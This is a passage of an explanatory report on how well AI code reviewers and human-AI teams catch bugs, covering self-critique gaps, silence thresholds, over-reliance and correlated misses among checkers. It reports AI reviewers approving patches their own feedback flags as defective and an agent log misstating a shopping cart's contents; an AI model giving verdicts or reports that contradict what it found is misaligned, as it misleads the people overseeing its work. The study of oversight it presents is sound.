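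Above medium effort, though, Opus 5.5 did more work and caught only one more wrong patch. When the researchers repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews, no verdict changed. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16 percent, but most of the remaining misses look more like failures to recognize the bug than lapses that a second try would correct.

An assistant can miss a bug even when it remembers the correct fix. Given only the written issue and not the code, Opus 5.5 reproduced about two thirds of the lines in Django's official fixes that weren't in the issue, so it had probably seen the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix, and 31 percent when it could recall only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a patch because it resembles the fix it remembers.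 Another possible explanation is that the issues it remembers best are harder to review, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The main weakness of the study is its definition of a wrong patch. The stricter tests come from the official fix and may check for behaviour that the issue did not require. A language model reviewed the 55 wrong patches and classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the issue in only 6, not required in 32, and unclear in most of the rest. Excluding those 32 leaves 23 wrong patches, and the advantage of high over low effort then no longer meets the study's statistical standard for any model. The researchers also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the data, but their main conclusions are the same with the original labels.

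So 45 percent is probably an overestimate of Opus 5.5's false acceptance rate. The finding that more effort helps is more believable, because the effect has the same direction in all three models and agrees with CRBugBench's result for GPT-5.6 Luna. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs this kind of AI review on every change. However, they registered their plan for Opus 5.5 in advance, and their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does little to promote such a tool.

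### Detecting a flaw without being able to name it

A model may carry information that a piece of work is bad and still fail to produce a useful criticism of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, devised a way to measure this at OpenAI. They trained language models on three jobs at once:

- a generator, which writes an answer, usually a summary of some aspect of a text
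- a discriminator, which estimates whether an answer contains a flaw
- a critic, which describes a flaw in words

One model did all three jobs, so whatever it had learned was in principle available for each.

To compare the discriminator with the critic, the researchers had the model write two summaries of the same text. They kept the one that the discriminator rated higher. Separately, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw. People then rated the summaries that each method had kept:

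gap = quality of the discriminator's choices − quality of the critic's choices

A positive gap means that the discriminator detected something about quality that the critiques did not convey. Saunders and colleagues call this the critique–discriminator gap, one of their three generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same as the models improved. It was also positive for a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that satisfy every clause of a formula. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading comprehension test, so the critiques were the better guide there. In the addition task, a critique only has to name one wrong digit.

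A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has identified a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that the discriminator might recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without detecting any particular mistake. That knowledge could help a person decide where to look, but it isn't specific enough to put in a bug report.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) found a signal of this kind in a small, more recent model. A simple statistical test on the model's internal activity could predict whether its code would be correct before it had written any. Given one task the model would solve and one it would fail, the test ranked them correctly about 88 percent of the time. Since no code existed yet, the signal can't have been about a particular bug, and it probably reflects how hard the task was for the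 model.

### Judging a solution wrong and finding the error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities on harder material. For one of its datasets, experts in biology, chemistry and physics prepared a correct and a subtly flawed solution to each of 191 very difficult questions. A model had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed and describe any error. Another model then checked whether the description matched the first error the experts had marked.

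| Model | Flawed solutions called flawed | Error correctly identified | Correct solutions called flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

GPT-4o marked about three quarters of the flawed solutions as flawed but found the error in only 41 percent. Recchia and colleagues conclude that recognising that a solution contains an error and explaining the error are different abilities.

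The gap between detecting flawed solutions and identifying their errors is probably real, but subtracting one score from the other exaggerates it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called nearly all the flawed solutions flawed, but it also called 62 percent of the correct ones flawed (last column). Much of its success therefore came from a tendency to call solutions flawed, rather than from knowledge it failed to express. The score for identifying errors also has a practical ceiling well below 100 percent. Even a model that had the correct solution beside the flawed one agreed with the experts about the first error only 73.8 percent of the time.

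More recently, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs, some correct and some with a known bug, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. When a model rightly rejected a buggy program, its explanation nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong output. The explanation matched the type of bug only 38 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the model and the set of programs.

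These figures probably understate how useful the explanations were. In the paper's example, a function that counts digits stops its loop when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation included both the faulty condition and the correct one, so a programmer could have used it to fix the bug quickly. It still counted as a mismatch because it also described part of the logic as missing, while the official category was a wrong value.

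### Describing a bug and passing the code

A model can also do the opposite and pass a wrong patch even though its feedback names the defect, which may matter more for someone relying on a checking assistant. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the models passed wrong patches 290 times across all settings. The written feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong in 111 of those reviews, and part of it in another 64.

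In 495 reviews of wrong patches, the models rejected the patch 205 times and fully named the defect in 146 of those rejections, or about 29 percent of all the reviews. But about 52 percent of the reviews named the defect somewhere. A team that merged every patch that passed, without reading the feedback, would miss the chance to act on defects the models had named.

Language models did this coding, and no person checked it. A review that mentioned a defect may also have been right to pass the patch, if the issue did not require the behaviour in question. Still, this is the most direct recent evidence that an assistant can leave much of what it recognises in its analysis out of its verdict.

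Jin and Chen found similar contradictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, gave 147 verdicts that contradicted its explanations. In 88 percent of those cases, it approved a program even though its explanation described a defect. GPT-4o mostly made the opposite error, rejecting programs that its explanations supported.

Asking for an explanation can also change the verdict. On one set of programs, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 36 percent of the correct ones when it answered only yes or no, and 74 percent when it also had to explain its answer. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 3.7 percent to zero. Asking for an explanation seems to have lowered the threshold of suspicion at which GPT-4o rejected a program, and developers can also set that threshold deliberately.

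### When developers want the assistant to stay silent

OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex coding models and runs it on every pull request inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately accepted "modestly reduced recall" to get more reliable comments. They argue that people stop using a safeguard that is slow or noisy, so it no longer helps them catch bugs.

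They want the reviewer to make comments that score highly on this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer is 50 percent sure that it has found a bug. Its comment would take 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm would do another 20 minutes' worth of damage by distracting the developer and reducing trust. If catching the bug would save two hours, the comment would save 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes on average, so the reviewer should make it. If catching the bug would save only 20 minutes, the comment would waste 10 minutes on average (10 − 10 − 10 = −10), so the reviewer should say nothing.

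With S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth making when

P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F)

In the example, the threshold is 21 percent for the serious bug and 75 percent for the minor one. When checking a report would be a greater burden than the bug itself, the threshold is above 100 percent, and the reviewer should leave the bug unreported even at 100 percent confidence.

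This is a sensible rule for a busy developer, but if S covers only the work of fixing the bug now, an assistant following it won't report small bugs that take much more work once other code depends on them. The formula also scores each comment separately, so it gives no value to knowing that the list is complete, which a person needs to know to conclude anything from a clean report.

OpenAI lets developers adjust the threshold for reporting a bug through instructions, which can range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Asking for more findings raises recall but lowers precision. Better models and tools can improve both. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole repository, had higher recall and precision than GPT-5.

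### How much recall the silence costs

Yang and colleagues compared two review prompts, which gives a rough idea of how the prompt affects the bugs a model reports. The standard prompt in CRBugBench tells the model to report only important findings, while the other asks for a comprehensive list ranked by severity. The table gives recall within the top five findings for each prompt.

| Model | Bugs found before merging: standard → comprehensive | Bugs found after merging: standard → comprehensive |
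|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% → 71.3% | 49.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% → 67.4% | 47.8% → 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% → 75.5% | 46.6% → 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% → 79.9% | 64.2% → 62.4% |

Three of the four models gained four to six points. The comprehensive prompt also encouraged them to explore, so some of the gain may come from better searching or more thought. But GPT-5.6 Sol processed less input text with this prompt than with the standard one, so it probably did not just read more code. A good part of the gain is probably bugs that it would otherwise have found but not reported.

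Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing, even though its lists grew by more than half. It already reported more than the other models, and many of the extra findings fell below the top five. For such a model, the number of findings the reader goes through matters more than the number the model leaves out. With the standard prompt, its recall on bugs found before merging was 86.0 percent for a reader who went through ten findings and 79.6 percent for one who stopped at five.

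Even with the comprehensive prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly half the bugs found after merging. Assistants do miss some bugs because they choose not to report them, which is unusually easy to reduce, but this seems to account for far fewer missed bugs than failing to recognize them.

### A more sensitive checker for training

Trębacz and colleagues use different settings when the checker is used to train a coding model. There, an automated check scores large numbers of attempts, and no developer has to read its warnings. A false alarm does less harm, so the researchers prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible and accept an oversensitive checker.

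The training check is also easier in one respect, because it can use extra information about what the task required. A reviewer in everyday use has to work out the developer's intention from incomplete descriptions and local habits. Trębacz and colleagues warn that one checker used for both purposes could fail at both. For instance, a coding model trained too hard to satisfy it might learn to write overly cautious code that frustrates users.

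Raising a checker's sensitivity helps only with the last step, when the checker decides whether a suspicion is strong enough to report. It will still miss any bug it never suspected.

### Lower recall on code from the same model

OpenAI's code reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues measured what share of known problems in OpenAI's own codebase the reviewer found as they varied how much computation it could use. That share was consistently higher for code written by people than for code written by Codex, and it fell faster for Codex's code as they reduced the computation. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify.

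They still conclude that the reviewer has so far remained "similarly effective" on both, based on how developers respond to its comments. Developers changed their code after 46 percent of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53 percent of those on pull requests written by people. These figures are close, but they cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they are nearer to a measure of precision than of recall and can't show whether it misses more bugs in Codex's code.

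The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself. The other 64 percent include, in unknown proportions, pull requests with no bugs, with bugs it missed, and with bugs it judged not worth mentioning. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start treating a clean review "as a guarantee of safety".

The recall test probably overstates the share of bugs the reviewer finds. Its list of known problems consists of those that an earlier AI reviewer flagged and people confirmed. If a newer model from the same company tends to overlook the same things, the bugs it is most likely to miss were never on the list.

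## What people catch with an assistant's help

The recall figures so far describe assistants working alone. The number of bugs that get through also depends on the person using the assistant, who may find bugs it missed or may search less because it has already checked. Early experiments on assisted people were encouraging, but some later ones found that help changes where people look without increasing the number of serious problems they find.

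### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran one of the early experiments in 2022, using the same models they used to measure the gap between detecting a flaw and describing it. They asked labelers, people paid to judge a model's output, to write as many criticisms as they could of a summary of one aspect of a longer text. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, either doing their best or deliberately including a subtle flaw. Assisted labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by its predictions of how helpful they would be, and could adopt any of them with a click.

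Assisted labelers found about 50 percent more flaws than unaided ones. To test whether they were accepting bad critiques, the researchers asked the people who had planted flaws to check the results. Labelers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without it, and the share of critiques that were valid hardly changed. Assisted labelers also found something wrong with 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent for unaided labelers. Minor flaws accounted for most of the gain, but assisted labelers found more major and critical ones too.

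Most of the flaws that assisted labelers listed came from the model's critiques, and they adopted about as many critiques as unaided labelers wrote in total. If they listed 1.5 times as many flaws as unaided labelers and adopted about two thirds of them from the model, they wrote about half as many themselves as unaided labelers did. This may be harmless if the model had already listed flaws they would have found, but they may also have searched less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

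Saunders and colleagues list seven limitations, but none of them covers flaws spread over many places. The closest one concerns flaws that the model can't put into words. They also point out that the task wasn't very hard for people, who needed at most about ten minutes, so the results might not carry over to harder work.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied code instead of summaries. Its assistant, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to criticise code. To produce training material, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT.

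The researchers tested the assistant on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made by itself. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average, but unlike the natural bugs, they weren't typical of a model's own mistakes. The natural bugs were easier because a person had already noticed each one, so neither set included natural bugs that people had overlooked.

In blind comparisons on the natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63 percent of the time. Those preferences reflect overall quality, which includes being accurate, concise and free of nitpicks, so they are weak evidence about recall. The researchers compared recall on the inserted bugs, and CriticGPT caught far more of them than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of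 code. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than the contractors did.

To test human-AI teams, the researchers gave contractors a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. The contractors could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. These teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer invented ones, so the people improved the assistant's precision but not its recall. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, as one would expect if they treated the job as checking a list.

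The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the first group, but it still shows that an assistant's help can expose flaws that an earlier check missed.

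McAleese and colleagues write that complex bugs can be spread across many lines and hard to locate or explain, and that they "have not investigated this case". Their programs were short and didn't require looking through several files, and CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage. That format works well for a single wrong line, but less well for two distant lines that are each reasonable and only fail together.

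### Expert developers with an AI review

Yang and colleagues cite a less encouraging experiment as a reason not to over-trust AI reviews. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, who had been programming for 11 years on average. They planted 48 problems in twelve small programs written in Java or Python, and the developers reviewed these under three conditions:

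- with no AI review
- with a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, which contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average
- with a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers wrote and presented as an AI review

Developers with ChatGPT's review found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems, the same as developers with no AI review. They reported more problems overall, 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted problems 2.2 on average and the other problems on ChatGPT's lists 1.6. One of the serious problems ChatGPT missed was that a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. The AI review didn't save time or make the developers more confident in their reviews.

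Surprisingly, the help added nothing. If the developers and ChatGPT had missed problems independently, together they should have found about 71 percent (1 − 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.71). Tufano and colleagues think the AI review narrowed the developers' attention to the places it mentioned. Developers without the review commented on 484 different lines in total, and developers with it commented on 371.

But ChatGPT may mostly have found problems that the developers would have found anyway, and the results with the complete list give this some support. Developers given that list kept its planted problems, four on average, and added 5.6 others. Developers with no AI review reported 7.7 problems, about two of them planted, so they also found between five and six others. If a list of problems generally made people stop looking, the developers with the complete list should have found fewer others. These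 figures are rough, but they suggest that overlap explains at least part of the result.

The experiment is also too small to settle the matter. Each condition had only 24 reviews, which Tufano and colleagues acknowledge may be too few. If a developer working alone has a 50 percent chance of finding a planted problem, their estimate is compatible with a chance anywhere from about 33 to 66 percent with ChatGPT's review. In addition, most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating parts of it, but didn't make it behave wrongly.

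GPT-4 is much weaker than current AI reviewers, and a better list would probably have helped. Developers with the complete list usually reported every planted problem. This is encouraging about how people handle correct reports, but it also means that what the team finds depends heavily on what the assistant lists.

### How a clean report can lead to a missed bug

Over-reliance means following an AI's output more than its accuracy justifies. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An assistant's report that lists no bugs could trigger both in the person reading it.

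Suppose a reviewer opens a pull request and the assistant has found nothing. The reviewer reasonably concludes that a bug is now less likely, so they read faster and stop sooner. This becomes over-reliance when they cut back more than the assistant's recall justifies. They notice that the tests pass and the code is tidy, and they count both as support for the clean report, although buggy code often passes its tests and looks tidy too. They assume an odd-looking condition is correct. Then they approve the change with more confidence than they would have had without the assistant, and nobody reviews it again.

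The best evidence for confirmation bias in this sort of work comes from answers to questions, not from code. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They updated their estimates after reading GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes.

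After doing research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in the argument made people more confident in its conclusion. A code reviewer could easily do the same by checking five things that work and taking them as evidence that a sixth works too.

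People were right 73 to 74 percent of the time. They would have scored 75 percent by always agreeing with GPT-4. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. The best two got 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. Still, the results fit the idea that seeing the AI's answer moves everyone's accuracy towards the AI's, including that of people who would have done better without it.

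Help with checking may also give people misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing AI agent. One participant believed the agent's log when it recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Only twelve people took part in that test, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

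### What a lost search costs

In a hypothetical set of 100 pull requests, each with one bug, a person working alone finds 50 of the bugs. An assistant finds 60 and never raises a false alarm, and the person confirms every bug it reports. The assistant gives the other 40 pull requests a clean report.

If the person searches for those 40 bugs as carefully as before, they find half, or 20, and the total is 80. If the clean report makes them search less, so that their own recall falls from 50 to 20 percent, they find only 8. The total is then 68, and the number of missed bugs rises from 20 to 32. The assistant has still helped, because the person would have found only 50 alone, but it has helped much less than it could have.

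With a weaker assistant, a person would catch more bugs working alone. If the assistant finds 30 of 100 bugs and the person finds 20 percent of the other 70, together they find 44.

| Assistant's own recall | Person alone | Together, if the person searches as before | Together, if the person's recall falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 80 | 68 |
| 30% | 50 | 65 | 44 |

In general, if the assistant's recall is a and the person's recall after a clean report is h′, then

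total recall = a + (1 − a) × h′

If the person's recall when working alone is h, the assistant makes things worse when

a < (h − h′) / (1 − h′)

Here the threshold is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. The strongest systems in *CR-Bench-v2*, at about 33 percent, would be just below it. Claude Opus 5, at 64 percent on Yang and colleagues' set of bugs found after merging, would be well above it.

The fall to 20 percent is made up, and none of the experiments described here measures the real fall. The example also assumes that the person finds the bugs the assistant missed as easily as any others. This is probably too optimistic, since the bugs that people overlook tend to be hard for AI reviewers too. But a reviewer who spends the time saved on riskier changes may catch extra bugs there, which the example doesn't count.

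### Changing what people see, and when

Over-reliance depends partly on what the assistant shows. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people fact-check AI-written sentences, concentrating on 280 that their AI checker was unsure about. On these, people's combined verdicts were right 71 percent of the time without help, compared with 61 percent for the checker. People relied on the checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence level. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had gathered, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

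As people got better with practice, however, even the plain evidence stopped helping, and the versions that included the checker's opinion became harmful. A single-session experiment could therefore overstate how much an assistant helps people who use it every day.

If this carries over to code, clean reports are a problem because they give the person a verdict with no evidence to check, the kind of information that led people to rely too much on the fact-checker. An assistant could instead list the files it read, the inputs it tried and the parts it didn't check, which would at least suggest where the person should look. None of these experiments tested that kind of report.

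Reviewers could also examine the code before they see the AI's findings. Tufano and colleagues recommend this, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people commit to an initial decision reduced over-reliance. But the reviewer then does a full search every time, so the AI doesn't save any work. Developers may also dislike this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared an AI review shown at the start with an assistant that developers could consult on demand. Developers mostly preferred to see the AI review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference doesn't show that they caught more bugs that way.

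Showing people the case against the AI's answer may also help. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some people read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. These people were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not more accurate overall. The equivalent for code would be an assistant that always presents the best argument that the code is broken, even when it rates a bug as unlikely. Reviewers would have to deal with more false alarms.

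### Assisted people against unaided people

People checked better with an assistant in most of these experiments, and in the others it made little difference. Labelers found more planted flaws with help, contractors wrote more thorough critiques, and fact-checkers were more accurate when they saw the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court debt cases against a list of legal requirements. With the assistant, reviewers made 47 to 62 percent fewer errors on three of the requirements, and the researchers found no evidence of reduced recall. One reason may be that the reviewers had to give an answer on every requirement, whereas a code reviewer has no such list and can stop searching at any point.

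Researchers sometimes use a harsher standard, comparing people who work with AI against whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which the assisted people did worse on average by this standard. That result matters if the alternative is to let the AI decide by itself. For a team choosing between assisted and unaided reviewers, the comparison with unaided people matters more, and the evidence there favours assistance.

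But most of these experiments couldn't have detected the harm from a clean report, because hardly anyone received one.

| Experiment | What people checked | Did anyone see a clean report on flawed work? |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries | No, the model always had to offer critiques |
| McAleese and colleagues | Short programs | No, CriticGPT had to comment on every program |
| Tufano and colleagues | Small programs | Yes, but only one of the twelve ChatGPT reviews was clean |
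| Recchia and colleagues | Answers to questions | No, but people saw wrong answers presented as right |
| Jain and colleagues | Factual sentences | In effect, when the AI wrongly rated a sentence accurate |

In McAleese and colleagues' test on "flawless" answers, CriticGPT could report that it had found no problems, but people saw its critique only when it had reported one. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the clean review covered a stopwatch program with four planted problems. Probably only two or three developers saw that review, and the researchers didn't analyse those developers' own reviews separately.

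Forcing the model to comment may have protected people from over-reliance, because they always had a reason to look at the work again. Assistants in everyday use can report nothing, and OpenAI's reviewer does so on most pull requests. The encouraging results from 2022 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence about how carefully people search when an assistant reports nothing.

Researchers could measure this with a simple experiment in which developers look for bugs in code with known bugs, half of them after seeing a clean AI review and half with no review. They would then compare how many bugs each group finds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of over-reliance among people who review AI-written pull requests as future work. A month later, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cited a recent literature survey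 that describes human–AI collaboration in code review as understudied.

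## Adding checkers and estimating what they all missed

If one assistant misses bugs, the obvious remedy is to add another checker, either a second AI system or a person who also searches the code. Suppose the two checkers have recall r₁ and r₂. The first misses a share 1 − r₁ of the bugs. If the second is just as likely to miss those bugs as any others, then

share missed by both = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

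joint recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

If checkers missed bugs independently of one another, two with 70 percent recall would both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the bugs. Three would miss 2.7 percent, and ten would miss about six in a million. A few dollars' worth of extra reviews would then close almost any oversight gap.

The weak point is the assumption that the second checker does as well on the bugs the first one missed. In practice, checkers often have correlated misses, which means that they miss the same bugs more often than chance would give. The general formula has a second term for this:

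share missed by both = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + φ√(r₁(1 − r₁) r₂(1 − r₂))

The correlation φ (phi) is 0 when the checkers' misses are unrelated. With two checkers at 70 percent recall and φ = 0.4, the share of bugs missed by both is 9 + 8.4 = 17.4 percent, nearly double the 9 percent expected at φ = 0. If φ = 1, both checkers miss the same 30 percent and the second finds no additional bugs.

Misses can be correlated even if the checkers have nothing in common, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose each checker catches 90 percent of the easy bugs and 50 percent of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Average recall is 70 percent, so the simple formula predicts that two checkers will both miss 9 percent of bugs. In fact they both miss 1 percent of the easy bugs and 25 percent of the hard ones, or 13 percent overall. The formula's relative error grows with the number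 of checkers, and with ten, the share missed by all is about 80 times the prediction. If one bug in ten is impossible for any of them to recognise, no number of checkers will get the missed share below 10 percent.

### How far people and AI reviewers overlap

CRBugBench shows how much this matters for a person and an AI reviewer, because half of its bugs are ones that human reviewers caught before merging and half are ones they missed. Yang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent of all the bugs, and that human reviewers and Opus 5 together caught 82.1 percent. Per 1,000 bugs, the figures are:

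| | Opus 5 caught it | Opus 5 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught it | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 missed 17.9 percent of the bugs, for a joint recall of 82.1 percent. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed 0.5 × 0.281, or 14 percent, and joint recall would have been about 86 percent. Opus 5 missed 35.8 percent of the bugs that people had missed and 20.4 percent of those they had caught. The correlation is fairly low (φ = 0.17), so adding an AI reviewer to a human one helps a great deal on these bugs.

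The 82.1 percent figure is not an estimate of what a typical team would achieve, because human recall is 50 percent only as a result of the researchers sampling 500 bugs that human reviewers caught and 500 that they missed. The researchers found roughly equal numbers of the two when collecting data, but say the balance would differ in projects with more or less thorough review. A more useful number is the 64.2 percent of human-missed bugs that Opus 5 caught. If the AI did equally well on the bugs other reviewers missed, joint recall would be 93 percent for reviewers who catch 80 percent alone and 71 percent for those who catch 20 percent. Both figures could be lower if reviewers relied too much on the AI.

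People and AI reviewers also have somewhat different strengths. In CRBugBench, people did relatively better than the AI reviewers on maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.7) and relatively worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability bugs (0.59). Some of this may come from how bugs enter the benchmark. A bug counts as missed by human reviewers only if somebody reported it later, and people are more likely to report a crash than a function that is awkward to maintain. Maintainability problems that human reviewers missed may therefore be absent from the data, which would make people look better at finding such problems than they are.

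For some kinds of work, AI reviewers raise almost none of the concerns that human reviewers do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three AI reviewers with access to the full project each raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of 1,962 validated concerns from human reviewers. The human reviewers had often objected that an instruction was incomplete or factually wrong, while the AI reviewers were more likely to comment on surface structure.

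In this case, adding a person helps a lot, but adding another AI reviewer helps very little, although the three AI reviewers ran on models from different developers. Even if no two of them had raised the same concern, together they would have covered less than 10 percent.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, decades before language models. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. This should make the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently.

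*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) points out that real systems already relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. On the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. This protects against a mistake in one program, but if both make the same mistake, their outputs match and the system stays connected. Similarly, two AI reviewers can both report no bugs in faulty code.

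To test the assumption, they had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work apart. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts they had found hardest.

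Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. A recent repeat makes the main finding hard to doubt. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

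On a million further inputs, at least two of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the coding system didn't reliably reduce these shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. A reviewer with the same misconception could think that code was correct.

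When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, majority voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that two shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The study used only one specification, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other software.

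### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than students at two universities, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar their mistakes are. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right 81 percent of the time and both be wrong 1 percent of the time, so they would match on 82 percent of questions by chance. The researchers start from a standard correction for this:

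similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models matched on 91 percent of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also reflects which wrong answer each model favours and how much probability it gives each option.

They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more strongly correlated errors among more accurate models, in a separate analysis that included 349 models from one leaderboard. If this trend continues, the simple formula for joint recall will become more misleading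 as AI reviewers improve, although each reviewer will miss fewer bugs.

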